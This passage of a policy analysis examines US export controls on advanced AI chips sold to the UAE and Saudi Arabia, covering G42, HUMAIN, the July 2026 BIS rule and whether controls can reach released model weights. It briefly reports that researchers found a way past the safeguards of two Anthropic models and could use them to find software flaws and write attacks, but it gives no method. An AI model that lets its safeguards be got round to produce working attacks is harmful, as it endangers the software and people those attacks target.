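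**Remote use from China.** Just Security reports that the export licences limited China's ability to use Emirati data centres remotely, but their exact wording is unknown. They could bar companies based in China, companies with Chinese owners anywhere, or only companies on an American blacklist. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary might be allowed under one of these versions and barred under another. The Saudi company HUMAIN has said that Chinese companies will not use its data centres, according to Tech Report.

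G42 has since built a system to give American officials more information. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot "Common Operating Picture" that uses cryptography to track each job on G42's American chips and continuously verify that only authorised customers are using them. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, called the system voluntary, so it was probably not a condition of the 2025 licences. A tamper-proof record would make it hard for G42 to hide a customer, but would not reveal that an approved customer was working for someone else.

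The fullest description of the physical and network security conditions comes from an opinion piece that the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote for Fox News after the May agreement. He said approved Emirati organisations would work in a "Regulated Technology Environment", with physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, validation by third parties and oversight by both governments. He did not say who would choose the auditors or whether anyone would publish their findings.

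Stealing chips in bulk from such a site would be difficult. GB300s usually come built into racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, and an auditor can count them. Smuggling is more likely before delivery or through smaller buyers. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including the UAE. Network security is harder to audit, because a thief can copy a closed model's weights from a server without removing the original, so the owner may not notice.

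The companies presumably have to report to BIS where the chips are, who uses them and what has gone wrong. These reports are useful only if they are honest or BIS can check them, and BIS has few staff abroad. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a rack is in the right building, but confirming what it did last month requires access to the operator's records and the expertise to interpret them.

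**Huawei hardware.** Amin said in October 2025 that HUMAIN had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). This public promise is clear but narrow, because Amin named one supplier and talked about purchases. Aramco, which had offered its data centres to the Chinese developer DeepSeek in February 2025, has since become HUMAIN's second-largest shareholder and is contributing computing assets. HUMAIN has not said publicly whether its guarantee covers equipment it receives this way.

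Saudi Arabia had also sought a compromise. Tech Report relays an unconfirmed report that it offered to keep Chinese and American chips in separate data centres. This would make it harder for Chinese engineers to examine American hardware, but would do little to advance the wider American aim of shutting Huawei out of the market.

The promises about Huawei do not cover software. HUMAIN could therefore commission humain-m3 from MiniMax in 2026 without breaking the guarantee Amin described, although other guarantees may have been relevant.

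The matching investment condition protects American industry more than American security. The White House described the match in terms of data centre size. Bloomberg's sources described a stricter exchange, in which the UAE matches the value of its chip shipments dollar for dollar. An official said the October licences came once the UAE had concrete investment plans.

The UAE can probably afford this easily. At roughly $40,000 a chip, 500,000 chips a year would cost $20 billion, or $200 billion over ten years. The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over that period, without breaking the total down into projects, so it could count investments it meant to make anyway. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in the week of the November approvals, but neither government has announced a formula that links the money to chips.

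### Releasing weights

No published condition mentions releasing model weights. The closest is a statement on the UAE embassy's website that the partnership sets a benchmark for "securing AI models, semiconductors and data". In context this means protecting models from theft, and weights that a developer has already published don't need that protection. The Microsoft–G42 agreement also covers "responsible AI", a phrase vague enough to include a limit on releases.

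G42's behaviour suggests that the agreement contains no general ban on releasing model weights. On the day Microsoft announced its investment, it also said it would offer Jais, which already had open weights, in its model catalogue. Inception, a G42 company, later helped to release the weights of Jais 2. But both models were far less capable than the best American ones, so a limit that applied only to very powerful models would not have covered either. A secret licence condition could contain such a limit.

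The conditions bar Chinese companies from renting G42's chips to train models. If they do not also restrict the release of model weights, those companies can still download any model that G42 trains on the chips and publishes.

### The dispute over diversion to China

Supporters of the sales argue that Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that the United States is safer if they use American equipment under American conditions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that Biden's restrictions had "forced these countries into China's arms". G42's history gives the supporters' argument some support, since the company gave up Huawei to get American technology and would have had no reason to do so if the United States had flatly refused to sell.

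Chinese competition was a weaker threat than Sacks implied. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE a few thousand chips of an older type, plus remote access to better systems in China, and had found little interest. Some of Trump's officials concluded that Huawei could not supply much. The United States was therefore in a strong position to ask for strict conditions, and these officials thought the May agreement did not set detailed enough ones.

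Sacks also said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. That is a better safeguard than a promise from G42, because those companies do most of their business in the United States and American courts have jurisdiction over their executives. It does not cover the chips approved in November, which G42 and HUMAIN could buy for themselves.

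Whether to trust G42 with American chips depends partly on its past. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China's military then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The report cited two sources, according to Middle East Eye. In its brief, FDD acknowledged that G42's involvement was unconfirmed, but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licences. Three weeks later Commerce approved the sale to G42.

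The alleged transfer came before G42's break with Huawei, so it may not reflect the company's current policy, but the same chairman and chief executive have run G42 throughout. The break was also less complete than it sounded. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. The report cites Bloomberg, which identified the firm as Lunate, also of Abu Dhabi.

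HUMAIN is too new to have a comparable record. Kahn reports that some security experts worry about it because Saudi Arabia has defence technology agreements with China and because Aramco openly uses DeepSeek's models. Using a downloaded Chinese model gives China no American technology, so the defence agreements seem the more serious concern.

The UAE bases its case on its longer history with American technology. Al Otaiba points out that the country has operated F-16 fighters and American missile defences for years, and has accepted strict safeguards on civil nuclear power since 2009. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a data centre can serve a forbidden customer without any chips going missing, whereas inspectors can account for aircraft and nuclear fuel by counting or weighing them.

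The Senate Democrats also object that private money may have influenced the conditions. Their report says that entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for half a billion dollars four days before the inauguration, and that Peng Xiao later joined its board. The timing does not prove that anyone traded chips for money. G42 waited ten months for an approval and then got about a third of what it wanted for one year, which is less than one would expect a bribe to buy. But the administration has not explained why it stopped insisting on American operators, and the financial tie is a good reason to want an explanation.

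Secrecy makes the security conditions harder to judge. People familiar with the approvals would not describe the specific conditions to Bloomberg, whose report The Edge Singapore carried. Some secrecy is reasonable, because American law generally keeps licence details confidential and a full description of a data centre's defences would help an attacker. But the government could publish the standards without revealing each site's defences, as the Biden administration did when it put its security requirements for trusted data centres into public regulations. Even Soliman, who supports the sales, wants the standards published so that investors know what to build.

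The conditions seem strong enough to stop anyone from physically removing thousands of chips. They seem less effective against customers who hide their identity, though outsiders cannot tell how well they address that risk because the relevant terms are secret. Buyers also have more reason to comply if they need another licence. G42 mostly stopped needing one when the American rule for the UAE changed in July 2026, but HUMAIN's suppliers still have to apply.

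## The July 2026 American rule for the UAE

From 10 July 2026, American companies could sell advanced AI chips to G42 without first getting a licence from BIS. BIS made the change in a final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect the day it was announced, without a public comment period. The rule is narrower than much of the news coverage suggested, because it keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE and exempts only a short list of recipients.

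### How the rule works

The EAR's country groups determine which licence exceptions an exporter can use. The UAE had been in the groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). BIS removed it from both and added it to A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other close American partners. An exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets exporters send many military and sensitive civilian goods to A:5 countries without an individual licence, provided they meet standard conditions and keep records.

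That move alone would have opened chip sales to nearly every company in the UAE. The EAR require a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces this only for the country groups it named in 2023, including D:4, and for companies with a headquarters or parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Because the UAE had left D:4, BIS stated separately that it would keep enforcing the requirement there. An ordinary Emirati company therefore still needs a licence for chips that a Japanese company can buy without one. BIS also restricted STA in the UAE to recipients it has approved, in a footnote that no other country in the group has.

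### The approved entities

BIS named the exempt recipients in a new supplement to the EAR.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Other goods under STA | Approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No date set |
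| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not approved |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed | No | Not approved |

A sale is exempt only if the organisation that finally receives the chips and every end user are on the list. A trader or shipping agent in between does not have to be listed.

The American companies got better terms than G42. They can also import security equipment such as thermal cameras for their data centres, and their approval covers all their subsidiaries. G42's entry names only the parent company and G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has a separate entry. Inception, the G42 company that helped make Jais, is not named, so it may not be able to import chips itself, though it could presumably use Core42's.

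Any other company in the UAE can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy, which also review ordinary licence applications, have no formal part in this process.

TII and MBZUAI are not on the list by name, and no published source appears to settle whether they count as government agencies, a term BIS did not define. TII has a fairly good claim to be one, because it is a research centre within Abu Dhabi's research council. But it belongs to the emirate rather than the federal government, and BIS may have meant only federal bodies when it wrote "government agencies of the UAE". MBZUAI's claim is weaker. Few people would call a university an agency, and BIS expressly excluded contractors and grantees of government agencies. A government-funded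 university could well be a grantee.

Both institutions can probably avoid the problem by renting computing time. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a customer who rents time on Core42's machines never receives a chip. On that reading, MBZUAI could train a model there without its own approval. The same reading would give access to customers whom Washington does not want.

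### The April 2027 deadline

In the rule's introduction, BIS said that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027" or apply to stay approved. The binding text, a note beneath the list, is stricter. Their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and the note does not mention becoming a U.S. company. Even an American-owned G42 would therefore seem to need BIS to publish a notice before the deadline.

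*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, from the law firm Skadden (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), quotes the introduction but wrongly gives the deadline as 10 April. The rule has 6 April in both places, which is 270 days after it took effect. The error may come from counting nine calendar months, which would have ended on 10 April.

BIS also left "U.S. companies" undefined. The phrase could mean companies incorporated in the United States, headquartered there or owned by Americans. Emirati officials seem to have had ownership in mind. They indicated that American investors would own most of G42, according to a July Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) summarised the Journal's reporting more mildly, saying that G42 was considering selling some of its shares.

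Bloomberg then reported in early September that G42 was holding exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, as summarised in Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). A day later, Bloomberg disclosed the talks about a majority stake. According to TNW, the options included an American majority shareholder or a new company set up in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. In early December 2026, four months before the deadline, there was still no public sign of a deal.

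An outright sale of G42 would be awkward for both sides. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and the new owners would control a company that the Emirati state relies on for computing. Setting up an American company to hold the chips looks easier, since the present owners could keep the rest of G42, but BIS has not said whether it would accept that. G42 could also apply to stay on the list. Microsoft's and Silver Lake's minority stakes were evidently not enough to get it a permanent place.

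### The UAE's part in the war with Iran

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war against Iran. The announcement also mentions the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology and its renewed promise to match its own data centre building with investment in the United States.

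The war was probably the deciding reason for the rule. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and had made its promises on diversion and investment by May 2025, yet BIS still made G42 apply for a licence and wait for months. *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026) dates the first chip shipment to June 2026, though the UAE's ambassador had already confirmed one in May. BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 only weeks later. According to the Wall Street Journal, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials approached the White House after the war began and pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits from the same defence status. G42 had also offered in February to let American officials monitor its chips, which may have made the decision easier to defend.

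The war has also made the Gulf a riskier place to put the chips. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among Iran's first targets. In July, Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles had hit its Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed. In a video, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI on the Abu Dhabi campus.

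Before the war, the UAE's great advantage was speed. By Just Security's figures, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months there and two years in the United States. Its model of the war's effect assumes a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment. Under those assumptions, returns probably fall below American ones. The insurance seems to matter least. For 35,000 chips at about $40,000 each, it would cost $7 million a year, which is small next to the income an operator loses by opening six months late. The war could also drive away engineers. Only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, so most of them could work elsewhere.

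Construction has nevertheless continued. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October that G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to start operating in 2026. *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (Combs, 2026), published the same month, quoted the UAE's ambassador calling the partnership with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever". His statement is weaker evidence than the construction schedule, because an ambassador would say this in any case.

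### Whether access is nearly unlimited

Just Security described the rule as giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. That description is fair as far as quantity is concerned. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the rule sets no cap on purchases, whereas officials had spoken in 2025 of up to 500,000 chips a year for the whole country. BIS estimated that the rule would save exporters about 50 licence applications a year, worth $950 in paperwork. The figure is so small because a single licence can cover so much. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that the change in chip access could be worth billions of dollars.

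The legal limits are on who gets the chips and what they do with them. BIS approved only G42 and Core42, and excluded other state-owned companies unless they apply, although Just Security wrote more broadly that "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" could now buy millions of chips. The exemption covers chips in the UAE, so it does not help G42 build in other countries where licences are required. G42 also cannot pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence.

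BIS also left in force part 744 of the EAR, which controls end uses and end users even when the destination and the buyer would otherwise be acceptable. These controls include the Entity List, an American blacklist of foreign organisations. A seller who knows that chips will serve Chinese military intelligence needs a licence even if the buyer is G42. Law firms stressed these limits to their clients, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) put the restriction to approved entities in its headline.

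But these controls depend heavily on what the seller knows. A licence condition can oblige G42 to check a customer before renting out any computing power, whereas Part 744 mostly allows BIS to punish someone after learning of a forbidden use. The critics' best point is Just Security's argument that the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres disappeared with the licences that contained them. The same may be true for chips already delivered, because the EAR generally release buyers from licence conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence. The conditions that BIS attached to G42's 35,000 chips in 2025 may therefore have lapsed too.

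The remaining safeguards are largely voluntary or private. G42 could presumably withdraw its monitoring system, and Microsoft would have to enforce its agreement with G42 itself. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but the bureau's chief has said enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The deadline gives G42 a strong reason to behave well, at least until April. The American companies on the list have no deadline, but BIS can enforce its rules against them through their U.S. headquarters.

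### Objections in Congress and the replies

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt on the day it appeared. She made a more detailed case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 5 August (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other country in A:5, belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls on conventional arms, missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons, and that it has not sought to join them. The table in the rule supports her point about membership, as it marks the UAE under A:5 but under none of the four groups.

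BIS answers this only indirectly in the rule, where it calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and describes close work with Emirati authorities against smuggling. A country can run good controls without joining the international groups. But the Commerce Department has not published the analysis behind its judgement, and its staff may have disagreed. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* cites five people, three of them former officials, who said the administration had ignored warnings from career employees.

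On 19 August two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Lutnick what the UAE had changed in its dealings with China to justify the upgrade. In their letter (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026), they complain that the department has shown no evidence that the UAE has fully ended its technology cooperation with China. Most American allies would fail that test. They also ask for the texts of any agreements on diversion, a more useful request because the texts would show whether the UAE took on new obligations in 2026. Just Security found no sign that it had.

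Other objections concern money. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company. BIS then singled out MGX for favourable treatment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that the rule contains no evidence that these dealings influenced it, though a regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence even if they had. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with the Trump family or its cryptocurrency company, but did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had.

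Chris McGuire, a former official in both the Trump and Biden administrations, objected that the sales would worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States and give China a back door. BIS promised in the rule's summary that the exemption would not compromise American data centre building, but the rule has no mechanism to ensure this, such as a cap or priority for American buyers.

Core42 rejected much of the criticism. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He also stressed that controls on the chips must be verified, at an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. G42 promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards". Outsiders cannot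 check these assurances, because G42 has not published what its safeguards require or what the monitoring has found. The assurances may well be sincere, and a company that wants its approval renewed has good reason to honour them.

Just Security expected political scrutiny to increase if control of Congress changed in November, and the Democrats won the midterm elections. BIS will probably have to decide on G42's status under harder questioning than it faced in July.

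### Saudi Arabia and Pax Silica

The rule did not change the requirements for Saudi Arabia, where HUMAIN's suppliers still need a licence for advanced chips, as do American cloud companies that want to install them there. Amazon can put chips in its own Abu Dhabi data centre without permission from BIS, but needs permission to do the same in Riyadh. An Emirati minister, Saeed Al Hajeri, celebrated the UAE as the first Arab nation in A:5, according to MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*. By early December 2026 there was no sign that BIS had given Saudi Arabia the same status.

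BIS has not explained the difference. The defence partnership accounts for part of it, since only the UAE and India are Major Defense Partners. Relations with China may account for more. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reported in September 2025 that the UAE was committing fully to American chips while Saudi Arabia kept warmer ties with Chinese companies, including a deal for Lenovo to make servers in the kingdom. HUMAIN's model from MiniMax came too late to affect the July decision, but it will not help the Saudi case. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar treatment, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over both.

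The UAE has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. The UAE Embassy's *AI/Tech* confirms its membership. Qatar appears to have joined in January 2026, but there is no clear evidence that Saudi Arabia has. Membership does not exempt a country from chip licences, and BIS did not mention the group in the July rule. Membership could still affect how Gulf companies get chips, because Jacob Helberg of the State Department has suggested extending G42's monitoring system across Pax Silica's members.

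## Whether American controls can reach released weights

The chip licences and the July exemption cover hardware, and no published American rule limits what a Gulf developer may do with a model after training it. The US government could try to limit a release by regulating the weights, attaching a condition to the chips used to train them, or using its authority over the developer. It has the most legal power over a buyer who still wants hardware and the least over weights that are already public.

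### How the EAR treat published technology

In the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "technology" is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that model weights probably count as technology. But the EAR do not apply to technology or software that is already published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough.

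American controls therefore seem unable to reach K2 Horizon. Apache 2.0 lets anyone copy and share the model, so a company in Shenzhen can download it from Hugging Face without anyone needing an export licence.

Models with more restrictive terms are a little less certain to qualify as published. TII's licences forbid some uses of Falcon, and the Falcon 180B licence also limits shared hosting, but people may still pass on copies, so those models probably qualify. The MiniMax licence that HUMAIN plans to use for humain-m3 requires larger companies to ask permission before any commercial use, which gives BIS a slightly stronger argument that the model is not published. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) likewise said that the exclusion of open models in general depended on the terms of their licences. The exclusion does not cover ALLaM 34B, because HUMAIN has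 never released it.

BIS has written two exceptions, which keep controls on some published encryption software and on files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use to make a gun. The second exception specifically covers posting files on the internet, and BIS would hardly have needed it if the EAR already stopped people from posting controlled technology. BIS could add a third exception for the weights of very capable models, but the regulation had no such exception in August 2026.

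An American developer would probably challenge such an exception under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that successive Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weights models.

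TII and MBZUAI could not count on the same defence, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Hugging Face, or Americans who wanted to download the models, might be able to sue in their place.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American export control on model weights. BIS added entry 4E091 to its control list for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Sending such weights anywhere in the world required a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS would normally have approved exports to 17 listed US allies and refused them everywhere else, including the whole Gulf. BIS acknowledged at the time that it knew of no model large enough to be covered.

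The rule applied only to closed weights, since published ones were outside the EAR. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported closed models trained with fewer operations without a licence. The exemption was reasonable, because there is little point in guarding a model when the public can download one trained with more computation.

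BIS extended the control to models trained abroad by adapting its foreign direct product rules, which it already used for chips made in foreign factories with American equipment. For weights, BIS treated the data centre as the factory. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, shows that the control covered weights above the threshold if a "complete plant" or a major component of one had produced them outside the United States and that plant or component was itself an advanced chip or computer subject to the EAR. The control applied regardless of the weights' destination, and a covered model remained covered after fine-tuning.

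The rule gave Gulf developers of very large models a reason to publish their weights. If Core42 had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed a licence from BIS to give the weights to a bank in Riyadh, or even to another company in Abu Dhabi, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal. If Core42 had instead posted the weights on Hugging Face, they would have become published technology, which needed no licence.

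Models built on someone else's open weights were also exempt unless the developer's additional training exceeded a limit, which two law firms describe differently. WilmerHale puts it at 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher, and ArentFox Schiff at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of those used for the most advanced open model. The Arabic training of humain-m3 took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is below both limits.

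When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, BIS promised to formally rescind it and later replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A year later, lawyers still described the policy as one of non-enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) covers guidance from May 2026 in which BIS had to explain which of its chip controls were still in effect. If the control on weights is still formally in the regulations, a later administration could revive it faster than it could write a new one. In practice, Gulf developers of closed models do not have to comply with it for now.

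### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, thirteen months after the same administration set that control aside, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. A US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use the models to find software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

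BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but never as broadly as it did with Anthropic. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign staff.

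Lutnick's first letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a section of the EAR on military intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered people with no link to military intelligence or to those countries, such as a Canadian accountant.

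The bigger weakness is the claim that using a model over the internet amounts to exporting it. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

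These objections matter much less for an open release, because the developer hands over the weights themselves. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face and called weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. BIS would therefore have a better case for barring an American developer from sending an unpublished weight file abroad than it had against Anthropic. No court has decided whether BIS could also bar the developer from uploading that file to a public website. The developer would argue that uploading is publication, and that published technology is outside the EAR. A win would help the government only if it came before the upload.

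To use the same tool against TII, BIS would first have to show that Falcon's weights were subject to the EAR. A model that an Emirati institute trains in Abu Dhabi is a foreign item, and BIS stopped enforcing the rule that tied such items to the American chips used to train them. Jais 2 had a closer connection to the United States because the team trained it on machines in California, and the EAR cover items located in the United States. Until the weights were published, BIS could have tried to stop the team from sending them to Abu Dhabi.

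The administration has since built a wider system for reviewing new American models, and its legal basis is no clearer. In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and pointed out that the government had not published its framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect the Gulf states as customers, whatever they decide about releasing their own weights.

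### Whether a chip licence could forbid publication

BIS could probably license chips on the condition that the buyer does not publish large models trained on them. The chips remain subject to the EAR in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and BIS already uses licences to control how buyers use them. A Gulf company that agreed to this condition and then published such a model would be in breach, and the fact that the weights were now public would not be a defence. The company would also struggle to raise a free speech objection in an American court, so this approach avoids the constitutional problem that a law on weights would face.

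Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS was once prepared to impose strict conditions of this kind. Foreign data centre operators could apply to become "validated end users", which would let them import chips without a licence for each shipment. A Gulf operator would have needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold. It would have had to store the model's weights in approved places, on dedicated machines in windowless server rooms, with guards or intrusion alarms.

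BIS also required any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a 428-gigabyte file, the size of humain-m3 at one byte per parameter, that means any connection faster than about 27 kilobytes a second, which is slower than ordinary home broadband.

BIS added that none of this should be read to "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An operator could therefore have lost its status for letting a thief copy a model, but not for publishing the model itself. The exemption was narrower than it sounds, because a model is unpublished while it is in training. A Gulf operator that meant to release a very large model might still have needed permission to train it, and BIS could have prevented the release by refusing that permission.

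No one appears to have publicly proposed a condition on chip exports that bans publishing model weights. The secret conditions of 2025 could contain one, but that seems unlikely because the Biden administration, which was stricter about chips, expressly ruled it out.

A ban would also be easier to impose on some developers than on others. HUMAIN's suppliers still need licences, so BIS could write the condition into the next one. G42 does not currently need a licence, but BIS could demand a promise before extending the company's approval beyond April 2027. MBZUAI rents or borrows much of its computing power, and a condition on chips in Abu Dhabi would not cover a model MBZUAI trained in California or France. BIS would have to impose the condition on the cloud company and require that company to police MBZUAI's plans.

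After the weights are released, BIS could stop the next chip shipment or fine the seller, but it could not recall the weights. The threat of enforcement deters only developers that expect to need more chips, which for now includes every serious developer in the Gulf.

### If G42 became an American company

If the talks about selling G42 to American owners lead to a sale, Washington would gain a different kind of legal power over the company. It could send G42 a letter like the one Anthropic received and enforce it through American courts against directors and assets in the United States. G42 would also become subject to rules limiting how American companies may help foreign military intelligence, even when no American goods are involved.

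How much this changed would depend on the form of the deal. Under the EAR, a company is foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States, so G42 would still be a foreign person if American investors bought most of the existing company. If G42 instead moved its parent company to Delaware and left its engineers in Abu Dhabi, an order that barred foreign persons from a new model would bar the parent from sharing the weights with most of its own staff. Anthropic had this problem for two weeks, even though far more of its workforce was American. If a new American company held only the chips, the models would stay where they are now.

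A sale of G42 would also bring fewer models under American authority than one might expect from the company's size. The Jais and Jais 2 weights are already public, so new owners could not recall them. Falcon and K2 would stay with TII and MBZUAI, which are not part of G42. Under American ownership, G42 might withdraw from joint projects like K2 Think, or refuse to rent chips for a release that worried the American government, but MBZUAI could look for computing power elsewhere.

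American developers with very powerful models now get requests from the government as well as orders. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If G42 were an American company, it could expect similar treatment for a model that powerful, but nothing it has published comes close to that level.

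G42 would also benefit, because as an American company it could claim First Amendment protection for publishing weights, which it cannot do from Abu Dhabi. Although Washington could punish G42 more easily, it would find it harder to stop the company from publishing, at least by formal means. G42 might still never use the right, because it depends on the government's goodwill for chips.

### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

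American officials have argued about open weights mostly because of China. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which independent tests placed within one generation of the best American models, and it published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, reports emerged that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. The Commerce Department had already looked at blocking them in 2025, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

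Officials complained of theft as well as danger. A White House official said Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, meaning it had trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones and that the government could sanction the companies responsible. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the administration is also considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the American export blacklist, or issuing an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

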